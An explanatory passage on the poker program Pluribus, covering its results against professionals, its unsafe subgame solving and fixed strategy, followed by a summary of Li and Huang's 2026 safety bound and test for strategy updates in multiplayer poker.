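| Format | Hands | Pluribus's winnings, big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus and five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
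| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Thirteen professionals took turns in the first format. In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information identifying their opponents, so they could not collude against the human.

Pluribus computed its blueprint strategy with a form of CFR, which is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in a six-player game. Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong humans in practice because they doubted that playing an equilibrium strategy would be wise, even if they could find one.

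Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents, partly because, as with Libratus, they could change strategy and exploit the adjustment. Another reason was that existing methods of adapting needed too many hands to compete with humans outside small games. The professionals, meanwhile, knew which player was Pluribus and could study its habits throughout the experiment.

Pluribus uses opponents' moves as evidence about their cards. During a hand, it uses a form of unsafe subgame solving, which estimates each opponent's range by assuming that the opponent has played as Pluribus would have. Brown and Sandholm chose this approach because it usually wins more than safe methods and runs about four times faster in Pluribus.

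The extra speed comes partly from ignoring hands that Pluribus would always have folded. An opponent who wrongly keeps such a hand holds cards that Pluribus has ruled out. To reduce the risk from such errors, Pluribus starts each search at the beginning of the current betting round and allows for the possibility that opponents changed strategy during that round. It also lets every player choose among four strategies for play beyond the end of its search, including versions of the blueprint that fold, call or raise more often.

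These precautions keep Pluribus from relying too heavily on one prediction, but they don't take into account how a particular opponent has played. Pluribus's victory shows that a fixed strategy can beat experts in a multiplayer game, but not how much more an adaptive program could win, particularly from weaker players who make larger mistakes.

### What "safe" can mean with several opponents

*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, November 2026) proves a safety result for programs that recompute their strategy during a hand. The result applies to a complete set of strategies, one for each player. Li and Huang calculate the set's best-response gap, which is the most any one player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays the same. This gap is zero in a Nash equilibrium.

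An update to the program's strategy is safe in this sense if it doesn't increase the gap. This is weaker than safety in a two-player game, because a small gap doesn't guarantee any minimum result against opponents who play differently.

Li and Huang use a game to illustrate the difficulty. The program starts with a strategy that gives every player zero, and its update then moves money from one opponent to another.

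| | Program | Opponent A | Opponent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the update | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| After the update, if A changes strategy | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The program loses nothing by updating, but A can now gain 1 by changing strategy, so the gap rises from 0 to 1. A's best possible result is still zero, so checking only whether A can do better than before would miss the problem. The program also has to check B, who has gained 1.

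The theorem limits how much an update can increase the gap:

new gap ≤ old gap + A + M + Θ + ε.

- A is the most the program could gain by changing its strategy in the subgame if all opponents followed the blueprint.
- M adds up how much more each opponent could win in the subgame than under the blueprint, by playing a best response to the new strategy.
- Θ limits how much the update can change the players' combined winnings. It is zero in poker without a house fee.
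- ε is the part of the possible gain A that the new strategy fails to achieve.

The limit includes the gain A because the program may win that money from an opponent who could have avoided the loss by playing differently earlier. An update can therefore improve the program's own result and still increase the gap.

Li and Huang turned a tighter version of this limit into a test. The program computes a new strategy and uses it only if the test shows the gap will rise by no more than 0.02 antes. Otherwise, it keeps the blueprint. They tried this on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker with blueprints of varying quality. The table shows results for the standard gadget game adapted from two-player poker.

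| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that raised the gap by more than 0.02 | 29% | 2% |
| Updates that passed the test | 41% | 86% |
| Harmful updates that passed the test | 0 | 0 |

The test rejected every harmful update, but it also rejected many harmless ones. In Kuhn poker with up to six players, it also rejected every harmful update. With six players, the test took about 27 seconds, while computing an update with a gadget game took a median of about 170 minutes.

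The proof requires the program to calculate best responses to the end of the hand. It does not yet cover searches that stop earlier and estimate the rest, as Pluribus's does in the early rounds when several players remain. The calculation of each opponent's possible gain also assumes that the other opponents follow the blueprint, so if one of them keeps making mistakes, the test doesn't show who will profit from those mistakes.
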